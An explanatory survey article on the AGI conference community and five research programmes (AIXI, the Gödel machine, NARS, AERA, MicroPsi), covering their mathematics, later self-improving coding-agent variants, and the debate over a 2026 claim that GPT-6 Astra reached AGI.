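# AIXI, the Gödel machine, NARS, AERA and MicroPsi, rival research programmes of the AGI conferences

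## The AGI conferences and the five research programmes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to handle a wide range of problems, including ones its designers did not foresee. A small community of researchers adopted the name and the goal in the early 2000s, when most work in artificial intelligence focused on single tasks such as chess or medical diagnosis. The community has met every year since 2008 at the Conference on Artificial General Intelligence. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term, chairs the conferences' steering committee and the AGI Society, the non-profit organisation that runs them.

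OpenCog is Goertzel's own project, an open-source software framework. Goertzel (2023) describes it in *Generative AI vs. AGI* as running symbolic reasoning, neural networks and evolutionary search over one shared network of knowledge. It is based on the idea that each established AI method captures part of a mind, and that general intelligence will come from making the methods work together on the same memory.

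Five other programmes, each with one principal author, are alternatives to that integrative plan. AIXI, by Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, starts from a mathematical definition of the best possible action in an unknown environment. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Pei Wang of Temple University built NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, on the assumption that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or time for its tasks. Kristinn Thórisson's group at Reykjavik University assumes similar limits for its system AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), which starts as a small seed of code and has to grow through experience. Joscha Bach's MicroPsi is based on Dietrich Dörner's psychological theory of how needs and motives drive human thought.

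### From Bethesda to San Francisco

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than the AGI conferences. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin chose *Artificial General Intelligence* as the title of a collection of research papers they were editing, after a discussion with several contributors, including Wang and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. It later emerged, as Goertzel concedes, that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. The book is dated 2007, although Wang (2007) gives its publication year as 2006 in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*.

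The book has chapters by Wang on NARS, Hutter on AIXI, and Schmidhuber on the Gödel machine and on OOPS, an earlier system that searches for programs. It has none on AERA or MicroPsi. In their opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel acknowledged that none of the approaches had yet had much success in AGI terms, that some were still being designed, and that the chapters contradicted one another so much that many of the authors had to be wrong on important points. They placed their own hopes in Novamente, an integrative system and the forerunner of OpenCog, but allowed that AGI might one day come from methods unrelated to anything in the book.

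In 2006 about 40 researchers attended a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. According to Wang, they disagreed about what AGI is and how to reach it, but shared the view that intelligence needs to be studied as a whole. Mainstream AI researchers did not share that view at the time, so the group set up its own conference, followed by a journal in 2009 and the AGI Society in 2011.

The University of Memphis hosted the first conference on 1–3 March 2008. The proceedings, Wang, Goertzel and Franklin's *Artificial General Intelligence 2008*, already contain Bach's "Seven Principles of Synthetic Intelligence", a paper by Wang on what people mean by "AI", and Sergey Pankov's attempt at a computable approximation to AIXI. In 2011 the conference was held at Google's headquarters in Mountain View. The organisers received more than 100 submissions and, by the AGI Society's figures, accepted 27% of the full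 papers. Schmidhuber and Thórisson edited the proceedings with Moshe Looks. The contents, listed in the computer-science bibliography dblp, include a paper on implementing Gödel machines, one on medical diagnosis with Wang's logic, one by Bach on motivation and one from Thórisson's circle on learning skills from demonstration. The rival programmes also borrowed from each other. Goertzel's group, for example, presented OpenPsi, a version of Dörner's theory rebuilt inside OpenCog.

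In *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang (2013) describe a meeting in Beijing, chaired by Wang. It had a single track, which is unusual for an AI conference, so everyone attended the same talks, including those on methods far from their own. Hutter gave a tutorial on ten years of AIXI. Schmidhuber and Thórisson, with three colleagues, won one of the prizes for a joint paper on why machines with limited resources have reason to be efficient and curious.

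Researchers behind four of the five programmes also help run the AGI Society and its conferences. Hutter and Goertzel both sit on the society's steering committee for the conferences. The society's *Leadership & Board* lists Wang as vice chair and editor of the journal, and Hutter, Thórisson and Bach as directors. All four already belonged to the first board, which the society's *Governance* dates to September 2011. Schmidhuber holds none of these posts, though he has spoken at the conferences and edited the 2011 volume. These roles are good evidence of standing within a small community but weak evidence of whether the systems work.

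In August 2025 the eighteenth conference was held at Thórisson's university in Reykjavik, where Thórisson and Bach gave keynotes alongside Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. *The 19th Annual AGI Conference* puts yearly attendance at over 500, including those who watch online. AGI-26 took place at San Francisco State University on 27–30 July 2026. In *Events*, the AGI Society announced speakers including Goertzel, Bach, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the biologist Michael Levin and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models. Bach was the only one of the five principal authors on that list. The AGI Society's call for papers, *AGI-26*, singled out combinations of neural and symbolic methods, a neuroscience-inspired approach called predictive coding, and practical early systems. The first theme is close to Goertzel's work.

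### Agents, programs and architectures

The programmes share some vocabulary, and a few terms recur throughout.

Much of the theory describes behaviour as a loop between an agent, which is the system that acts, and an environment, which is everything it acts upon. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The agent then chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far. The reward is a number, and the agent tries to maximise the total $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m$ over its $m$ steps. In chess the action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward might stay at 0 until the end of the game, when a win brings 1.

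Theorists like this scheme because nearly any task fits it. But it assumes that someone outside the agent has fixed the goal in advance. Goertzel objects that a more open-ended mind would develop its goals as it went along, so the goal could not be clearly separated from the system pursuing it.

Reasoning about every possible environment at once requires an exact definition of a program, which Alan Turing supplied in 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a head that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can read a description of any other Turing machine from the tape and imitate it. A universal machine is in effect an ordinary computer with unlimited memory. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, no mechanical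 procedure can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that Hutter's results apply to the physical world only if the thesis holds there, and that the physicist Roger Penrose is among the few who doubt it.

Programs in turn give a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols $x$ is the length of the shortest program $p$ that makes a universal machine $U$ print $x$ and stop:

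$$K_U(x) = \min\{\, \text{length}(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

A million zeros have low complexity, since a one-line program can print them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near its own length, because there is no pattern for a shorter program to exploit. The choice of universal machine matters little for long strings, because one machine can simulate another with a translator of fixed length, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant. A more serious limitation is that no program can compute $K$ for every string. To be sure of having found the shortest program, one would have to know which of the shorter candidates eventually halt, and Turing proved that no general method can determine this. $K$ is still useful in theory. Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on it in the 1960s. Leaving technicalities aside, its core idea is that the shortest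 program that reproduces a sequence is also the best guide to how the sequence continues.

A cognitive architecture is a design for memory, perception, reasoning and action that is meant to support a whole mind. The design stays fixed while the system's knowledge changes with experience. Goertzel summarises a "standard model" that researchers drew from several such architectures. In it, perception and movement communicate through a short-term working memory, which also draws on two long-term stores, one for facts and one for skills. Behaviour arises from a cycle of around 50 milliseconds that selects one action at a time.

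A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Training adjusts the network's many internal numbers until its predictions fit a vast body of writing. The trained network can then write by predicting one piece after another. Engineers design the network, but they do not write facts or a step-by-step reasoning procedure into it. The leading AI systems of 2026 are based on language models, and none of the five programmes started from them.

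### Goertzel's classification

Pennachin and Goertzel sorted the field into eight categories in their 2007 volume and predicted that a different list would seem more natural within ten years. Seven years later, Goertzel's survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014) used four categories: symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and universalist. Goertzel took the first three from a survey that Włodzisław Duch and two colleagues had presented at the Memphis conference, and added the fourth.

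Symbolic designs treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols that stand for things in the world. In emergentist designs, reasoning and all other mental abilities are meant to arise from simpler processes, as in a neural network. Hybrid designs combine the two. Universalist researchers begin with an algorithm that would be extraordinarily intelligent given an unrealistic amount of computing power, then look for ways to scale it down.

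Goertzel puts AIXI and the Gödel machine in the universalist class and OpenCog in the hybrid one. Pennachin and Goertzel had earlier described NARS as symbolic, but somewhat closer to neural networks than older logic-based systems were, because it handles uncertainty and forms its statements from experience. MicroPsi fits best among the hybrids, because its basic structure, the "node net", can hold plans, probabilistic models and neural networks. AERA is harder to place because it reasons over explicit causal models, which makes it look symbolic, but has to build nearly all of those models itself.

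Goertzel's labels should perhaps not carry much weight. Wang sorts the projects differently, by which aspect of human intelligence each tries to reproduce and whether it grows out of a single technique. He groups AIXI, NARS and AERA together as attempts to capture a general principle of intelligence by unified means. He places OpenCog and MicroPsi among the projects that design an architecture first and fill in the modules afterwards, though he thinks OpenCog aims at cognitive functions and MicroPsi at human-like behaviour. So AIXI and NARS are close in purpose, even though their methods differ greatly. Goertzel's scheme also slightly favours the hybrid class, which includes OpenCog, by presenting it as a response to the weaknesses of the others.

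Language models challenge the scheme further. In 2015 Goertzel wrote that nobody had achieved abstract reasoning or complex language processing with a purely emergentist system. In 2023 he classed language models as broadly emergentist and withdrew the claim about language. He still held that improving them step by step was not a practical way to reach human-level AGI, because their abilities, however wide, stayed within the range of tasks that people had already put on the Internet. This view rests on an assumption that most of the conference community has shared, that building a general intelligence is a different kind of undertaking from building a narrow one. Goertzel calls this the core AGI hypothesis. Many who came to the subject through deep learning expect instead to reach general intelligence by steadily improving the networks they have.

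### The AGI Society on GPT-6 Astra

That disagreement became a public matter in September 2026, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-6 Astra and spoke of a new era, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI was already here, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said it had arrived. The AGI Society replied on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which noted that neither man had given a definition or a threshold and compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed.

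Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive worlds whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions, it scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, found in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that with the adapter the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. The result also counts against Goertzel's 2023 position, since coping with such worlds takes much more than repeating tasks from the Internet.

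ARC Prize itself warns against reading a perfect score as proof of AGI, and the AGI Society says that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." The candidates it lists include Turing's imitation game, Nils Nilsson's employment test, which requires a machine to do the jobs people do for pay, and a set of ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the abilities that such proposals cover. Within days of these statements, OpenAI had also disclosed a proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, the proof came from a more capable internal model, and Astra formalised and verified it. The society raised the question of which system should get the credit. When it wrote, the proof was still under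 independent scrutiny.

In 2014 Goertzel thought that human-level AGI would be fairly easy to recognise, for instance by the Turing test or by a robot graduating from school, and that the hard problem was measuring partial progress. Wang takes a stricter view in the February 2026 version of his introduction. He holds that as long as researchers disagree about what AGI is, an announcement that someone has achieved it is only a personal opinion.

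## AIXI and the Gödel machine, which start from proofs of optimality

Hutter avoids the dispute over what AGI means by defining the best possible agent mathematically. This agent, AIXI, dates from 2000 and earns the highest expected reward open to an agent that knows nothing about its environment except that some program could simulate it. No computer can run AIXI, because its definition depends on Kolmogorov complexities. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine in 2003 for real hardware. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, possibly a poor one, and its proof of optimality covers the changes it makes to its own code.

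### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction, which takes every program that reproduces the data so far and combines their continuations. A program $n$ bits long has weight $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves its influence. Suppose the data are 0s and 1s from a computable random source $\mu$. Solomonoff proved that the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over infinitely many steps, have an expected total of at most $\frac{\ln 2}{2}K(\mu)$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $\mu$. Because this bound is finite, the errors must tend to zero. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 347.

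Hutter applied the same weighting to environments. An environment $\nu$ assigns a probability to each percept $e_t$ (the observation and reward together), given the actions and percepts so far. AIXI adds all computable environments into one mixture $\xi$:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

Here $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the probability that $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1 \dots e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1 \dots a_t$. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) states the definition for any positive weights $w(\nu)$. Hutter sets $w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$.

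As the agent gathers experience, Bayes' rule shifts the weights towards environments that predicted it well:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = \frac{2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. An environment that ruled out something the agent has seen drops to zero. AIXI then looks ahead to the last step $m$ and takes the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_t + \dots + r_m)\; \xi(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t}, a_{t:m})$$

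The sums average over what the environment might do, and each maximum assumes that the agent will choose the best action at that step. Newer work usually replaces the fixed end $m$ with a discount factor, which makes distant rewards count for less.

Suppose AIXI must choose between two actions without knowing whether it is in environment X or Y. X takes 3 bits to describe and Y takes 6, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64, which gives odds of 8 to 1 in favour of X. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights become 8/9 and 1/9. Action A yields a reward of 0.2 in X and nothing in Y, while action B yields nothing in X and 1 in Y. The expected reward is about 0.18 for A and 0.11 for B, so AIXI takes A. If X takes 6 bits and Y takes 3 in a different programming language, the odds become 1 to 8, the expected reward is about 0.02 for A and 0.89 for B, and AIXI takes B. A has the higher expected reward only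 when the odds in favour of X are above 5 to 1.

Only the language changed in this example, not the two environments. Switching universal machines can change $K$ by a constant, which becomes a factor in the weight because $K$ is in the exponent. A difference of 20 bits multiplies the odds by about a million.

The same sum gives a measure of intelligence, which Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. The score of an agent with policy $\pi$ is

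$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent scores well by succeeding in many environments, and simple ones count most. AIXI has the highest possible score, but this is true by construction, since AIXI maximises exactly this quantity.

### The trouble with priors

A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so the data eventually correct a bad prior. An agent sees only the results of the actions it took, so if its prior makes an action look disastrous, it may never try that action and never find out that the prior was wrong.

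Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some universal priors make AIXI behave badly. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives most of its weight to environments where rewards stop permanently once the agent departs from that policy. AIXI with this prior follows the policy as long as the rewards it expects do not fall too close to zero. The prior is still universal because every computable environment keeps a positive weight. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes two more such priors. The indifference prior scrambles the agent's actions with equally weighted strings of bits, so that no action looks better than another within a fixed horizon. The Gödel prior keeps AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, from acting at all.

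Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, and that Legg–Hutter intelligence is subjective for the same reason. An agent that ranks first under one machine can rank near the bottom under another. AIXI remains optimal with respect to its own prior, but it is hard to see why that matters without a reason to prefer one machine to the others, and nobody has found a reason that is widely accepted.

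Even with a sensible prior, AIXI is not guaranteed to eventually match the best policy in every environment. Kim and Lee cite a theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter about agents that never act at random, including AIXI. For any margin below a quarter of the reward scale, there is an environment where such an agent repeatedly falls short of the best policy by more than that margin, however long it runs.

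### Computable versions

Hutter addressed AIXI's uncomputability with AIXItl, which considers only programs at most $l$ bits long and runs each for at most $t$ steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward the program will obtain. In a set-up phase, AIXItl searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its reward. To choose each action after that, it runs all the programs for which it found a proof and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl performs at least as well as any program within the same limits whose estimates have such a proof.

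AIXItl, the version of AIXI that considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps per action, needs up to about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps to choose each action. A limit of 100 bits, roughly a dozen characters of text, allows about $10^{30}$ programs. A machine executing $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run each of them for a single step. Pei Wang's objection that real systems never have such resources applies to AIXItl almost as much as to AIXI.

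Joel Veness and four colleagues, including Hutter, gave up the guarantee of optimality to build an agent that could actually run. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011) replaced the mixture over all programs with a mixture over prediction trees that use only a limited number of recent bits, and replaced the exhaustive look-ahead with random samples of possible futures. With no knowledge of the rules, the same agent learned small mazes, noughts and crosses, a simplified poker, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the board. It came close to the best possible score on most of the small games. In Pac-Man it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Neural networks soon mastered much larger games, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

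### The theory since 2025

AIXI builds a model of the environment and uses the model to plan. Much practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning the agent learns directly how much reward tends to follow each action. Whether a model-free agent could be optimal in such general environments was an open problem until Kim and Lee published AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) in February 2026.

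AIQI uses a universal-style mixture to predict, for each available action, the total reward it will receive over the next $H$ steps, rounded to one of $M$ levels. It usually takes the action with the highest expected total, but with a small probability it acts at random. Because the total for a given step only becomes known $H$ steps later, AIQI writes totals into its history at intervals of at least $H$ steps and keeps a separate predictor for each position within the interval.

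Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's performance eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best policy's. Its random actions supply the exploration that AIXI lacks. But the proof assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the predictors AIQI considers must already include the correct one, which depends on AIQI's own behaviour. Kim and Lee can meet this condition with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may consult the oracle too. They also ran experiments with a computable approximation, but the theorem applies to the ideal agent.

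AIXI is also separate from its environment, whereas a real agent is part of the world and other agents form beliefs about it. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring raised this problem at the 2011 AGI conference in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, which places AIXI-like agents in worlds that can read the agent's code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-wrote, goes further by giving its agents beliefs about whole universes that contain them, so that they predict their own actions along with everything else.

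The change affects what the agents do in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where two copies of one agent each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so classical game theory recommends defecting, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. An agent that predicts itself treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's, and cooperates. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because one copy's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues defend it as rational for agents that know they resemble each other. Their construction also relies on reflective oracles.

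Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in language models, which predict both incoming text and their own output. The comparison with Solomonoff induction has some experimental support. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, again including Hutter, tested language models as compressors, since a good predictor can be used to give likely symbols short codes. A model trained mainly on text shrank patches of images to 43.4% of their size, against 58.5% for PNG, and speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model, which would count in a theory based on program length. AIXI also uses its predictions to plan. According to Meulemans and colleagues, developers of language models usually treat the predictive model as a starting point for reward training instead.

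### The Gödel machine step by step

Schmidhuber objected that AIXItl's computationally demanding parts never change. The Gödel machine can change any part of its software, including the part that looks for changes. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer with a single life of $T$ steps. Its initial software contains a solver, which can be any learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The machine's goal is to maximise a utility function $u$, typically the expected sum of rewards from now until $T$.

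The proof searcher works from axioms. Some specify how each hardware instruction changes the memory. Others define $u$ and state what earns reward, what resources computation uses, and what the designers know about the environment. The axioms also include the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability, and the machine's own initial code. This code can contain its own description without circularity, just as some programs print their own source code.

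The searcher runs "proof techniques", short programs whose output is a proof, instead of listing proofs one by one. It divides its time among them according to a prior probability. In round $i$, a technique with probability $P$ runs for $2^i P$ steps, so one with probability 1/1,024 gets a single step in round 10 and 1,024 steps in round 20. This makes the search slower than the best technique by at most a constant factor, roughly $1/P$. For a technique made of 100 two-way choices, the constant is $2^{100}$, the same number that made AIXItl impractical. The Gödel machine can in principle rewrite its searcher to reduce the constant, but the original searcher must first find the proof that justifies the rewrite.

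While it searches, the machine also proposes replacement programs. It is looking for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, which in simplified notation is

$$u(\text{switch to the new program at time } t_1) \;>\; u(\text{do not switch, and keep searching})$$

Once it has the proof, it hands control to the new program if there is still time before $t_1$. The new program may overwrite the solver, the searcher or both.

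The argument for global optimality depends on the right-hand side of the target theorem, which covers everything the machine would do if it kept searching, including any better rewrite it would find later. If waiting were the better option, the theorem would be false, and a consistent set of axioms cannot prove a false theorem of this kind. So any switch the machine makes is at least as good as waiting for whatever else its searcher might produce. This result is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the current searcher, and does not show that the new program is the best possible.

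Schmidhuber's example of an easy case is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. Suppose the subroutine would otherwise use a million steps of the machine's remaining lifetime, and the rewrite takes a thousand. The rewrite saves about 500,000 steps, and waiting only delays the saving. The machine needs to prove that rewriting now has a higher expected utility than waiting, but it doesn't have to calculate either value. In another example, the initial solver is AIXItl, and the environment gives a reward each time the machine presses a lever. A short proof shows that the machine should interrupt AIXItl's long set-up phase and start pressing.

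Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the Gödel machine must pass over a real improvement if its axioms cannot prove that it is one. It must also ignore improvements whose proofs are too long for its memory or lifetime. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that no procedure can decide in general whether a self-modification is an improvement. Schmidhuber was not troubled by such limits, because he thought people could not do much without a proof either. That reply seems too quick, since engineers often improve programs without proofs, by trying a change and measuring what happens.

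### Attempts to build one

At the 2011 conference, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber presented *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, a specification meant for programmers. The original utility function added up rewards over future time steps, which is awkward to code. They replaced time with a continuation, a data structure that describes what a program will do next, so the machine can step through the planned instructions and add up the rewards they lead to. They also required the machine to judge every rewrite by its existing utility function, because otherwise it could justify a rewrite by changing what counts as an improvement. The machine could search for rewrites either by generating candidate programs and testing them in a protected copy of itself, or by deriving theorems until one had the right form.

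By then they had a virtual machine and a special programming language, and described the full Gödel machine as an ongoing effort. It was still under construction in October 2013, when Steunebrink gave an interview to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, he considered the problem of self-inspection solved. The system, called Sleight, could interrupt and examine a running program at about 50 million points per second on a desktop computer. The reasoning was unfinished, and nobody knew how automated theorem provers would handle proofs about a running program that contained the prover.

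Steunebrink also mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. It implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove, as a general rule, that whatever it proves is true. A Gödel machine may therefore be unable to show that a successor with the same axioms will make only good changes, even though it relies on those axioms itself. Steunebrink was meanwhile working with Thórisson's group on AERA.

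### Evidence in place of proof

Current systems named after the Gödel machine no longer rely on proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that proving a change beneficial is impossible in practice for most AI systems. For example, an extra testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. Their system instead tries each change and measures the result.

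The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a language model with a simple set of tools. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies its own failures and edits its own code, and the new version takes a coding test. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one. After 80 rounds, the share of solved tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real problems in open-source software, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks. Variants without the archive, or with a fixed agent making all the edits, did worse.

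The system kept the language model frozen and rewrote the software around it, for example by adding finer editing tools and a step that compares several attempted solutions. It could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, whereas Schmidhuber's machine could rewrite its own search. The gains carried over when Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer model, which solved 59.5% of the tasks in the finished agent, against 19.0% in the original agent.

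Schmidhuber's group then built a system that tries to recover some of the original Gödel machine's foresight. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is a weak guide to how good its descendants will be. They rate an agent by pooling its results with those of all its descendants. Suppose one agent passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 10 of 40, while another passes 4 of 10 and its descendants 26 of 40. The pooled rates are 32% and 60%, so the search favours the second agent, although its own score is lower. The method reached 56.67% on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked part of the test, and used less than half the computing time of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

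The paper includes a theorem that perfect knowledge of family potential would be enough to implement a Gödel machine. The theorem makes the strong assumptions that tests are repeatable, only the final agent counts, and proofs use no resources. Schmidhuber's machine had a single lifetime, and every step of its search used up some of that time, which was much of the difficulty.

More recent versions score far higher. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare its failures on several tasks, or study how an agent from another family handled the same task. Using an open-weight Qwen model, they raised the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, from 50.8% to 93.3% without retraining the model.

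None of these systems limits the chance of adopting a change that only looked good by luck. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds such a limit. A new version has to beat the current one in a statistical test on fresh data, and the permitted chances of a false acceptance add up to a fixed total across all tests. If the total is 5%, the first test may have a 2.5% chance, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42% and so on. The chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement then stays below 5%, provided the tests are valid. In one of the paper's simulations, a system that adopted any change that passed a quick check made at least one such mistake in 76.5% of runs.

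This caution requires many comparisons, however, especially when the gain is small. By one of Wu and colleagues' formulas, about 236,000 comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of confirming a gain of one percentage point in the first test, though fewer might do. A gain of ten points needs only a hundredth as many. The demonstration on a real learning system covered only two changes, one accepted and one rejected. The machine is also not allowed to alter the part that runs the tests.

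### Theorem provers and missing axioms

Steunebrink's doubts about theorem provers date from 2013. Language models now write research-level proofs that a computer can check, as GPT-6 Astra did when it formalised the Navier–Stokes argument. This probably removes the obstacle for some rewrites. If a subroutine is ordinary code, a strong prover could show from the hardware axioms alone that a new version gives the same output in half the steps.

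For a change to a coding agent, by contrast, a better prover would not be enough. Wu and colleagues say the practical difficulty is obtaining both the model of the system and the proof. The trained network is a program like any other, so the axioms could list every one of its numbers. But they would also have to describe the tasks the agent will meet, and nobody can write those down in advance. Even if the tasks were known, a proof about billions of multiplications might take no fewer steps than running the network. Löb's theorem also limits what can be proved from the axioms, however good the prover is.

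Schmidhuber's original design may allow a middle way between proof and testing. One of its instructions turns the observed contents of memory into theorems, so a proof can use test results. With an added axiom that future tasks resemble the test tasks, a prover might derive that a new version will probably do better. This would be close to Wu and colleagues' statistical test in logical form, and only as reliable as the added axiom, which rests on experience. It would also prove less than the target theorem, which compares the machine's entire future with and without the switch.

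## NARS and AERA, which start from scarce knowledge and time

AIXI's definition allows unlimited computation before each action. The Gödel machine is designed for real hardware, but it would have to prove a theorem before it could change its own code. Pei Wang thinks a mind never has that much time or knowledge. His *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition he has defended since the 1990s.

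"Insufficient" is a stronger condition than "limited". A pocket calculator has limited memory, but it accepts only problems it can solve, so its resources always suffice. Wang means a system with fixed speed and memory that works in real time and accepts any task its input language can express. New tasks arrive while it is busy with old ones, answers lose value the longer they take, and new information may contradict its existing beliefs. Under these conditions the system cannot guarantee a correct answer and can only give the best one it can find with the knowledge and resources it has.

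Wang considers a system adaptive if it changes its behaviour based on its experience, even if the future turns out differently and the change makes things worse. He therefore treats a fixed ability as the opposite of intelligence. A sorting program that never makes a mistake has no intelligence in this sense, although in an unchanging environment a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient than a system that learns.

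### The dispute with Legg and Hutter

Legg and Hutter had already considered Wang's definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they presented their own measure. They called its mention of resources "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible machine has limits, the definition need not mention them. If the limits are not fundamental, someone might invent a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They also want efficient algorithms but treat efficiency as a separate goal.

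Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, at least implicitly. He also thinks people do not usually call it intelligent to examine all possibilities and pick the best, which is roughly what AIXI does. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "intelligence". Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its results, so they would count an absurdly large look-up table as intelligent if it did well in enough environments. Under Wang's definition, a table that never changes could not be intelligent, however good its answers.

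Wang also objects, less convincingly, that AIXI's actions can change its rewards but not its environment, because the theory treats the environment as a computable probability distribution. But Hutter's theory fixes only the rule that produces the percepts. The percepts depend on everything the agent has done, so an agent that destroys a bridge can later find it gone.

Legg and Hutter also defend the use of an ideal that nobody can build. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, and they do not weaken this definition just because no test can check for every regularity. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which Hutter co-wrote, compares AIXI to a complete search of all chess games. No computer can complete that search, but Deep Blue beat the world champion by approximating it. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter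 points to approximations of AIXI that learned simple games without being given the rules.

The chess comparison works well for prediction and planning, where a program can consider fewer hypotheses or look fewer moves ahead. It helps less with the problems Wang cares about most, such as deciding which of several tasks to think about first and what to forget. An agent with unlimited time never faces these problems, so AIXI contains no ideal solution to them that an engineer could scale down.

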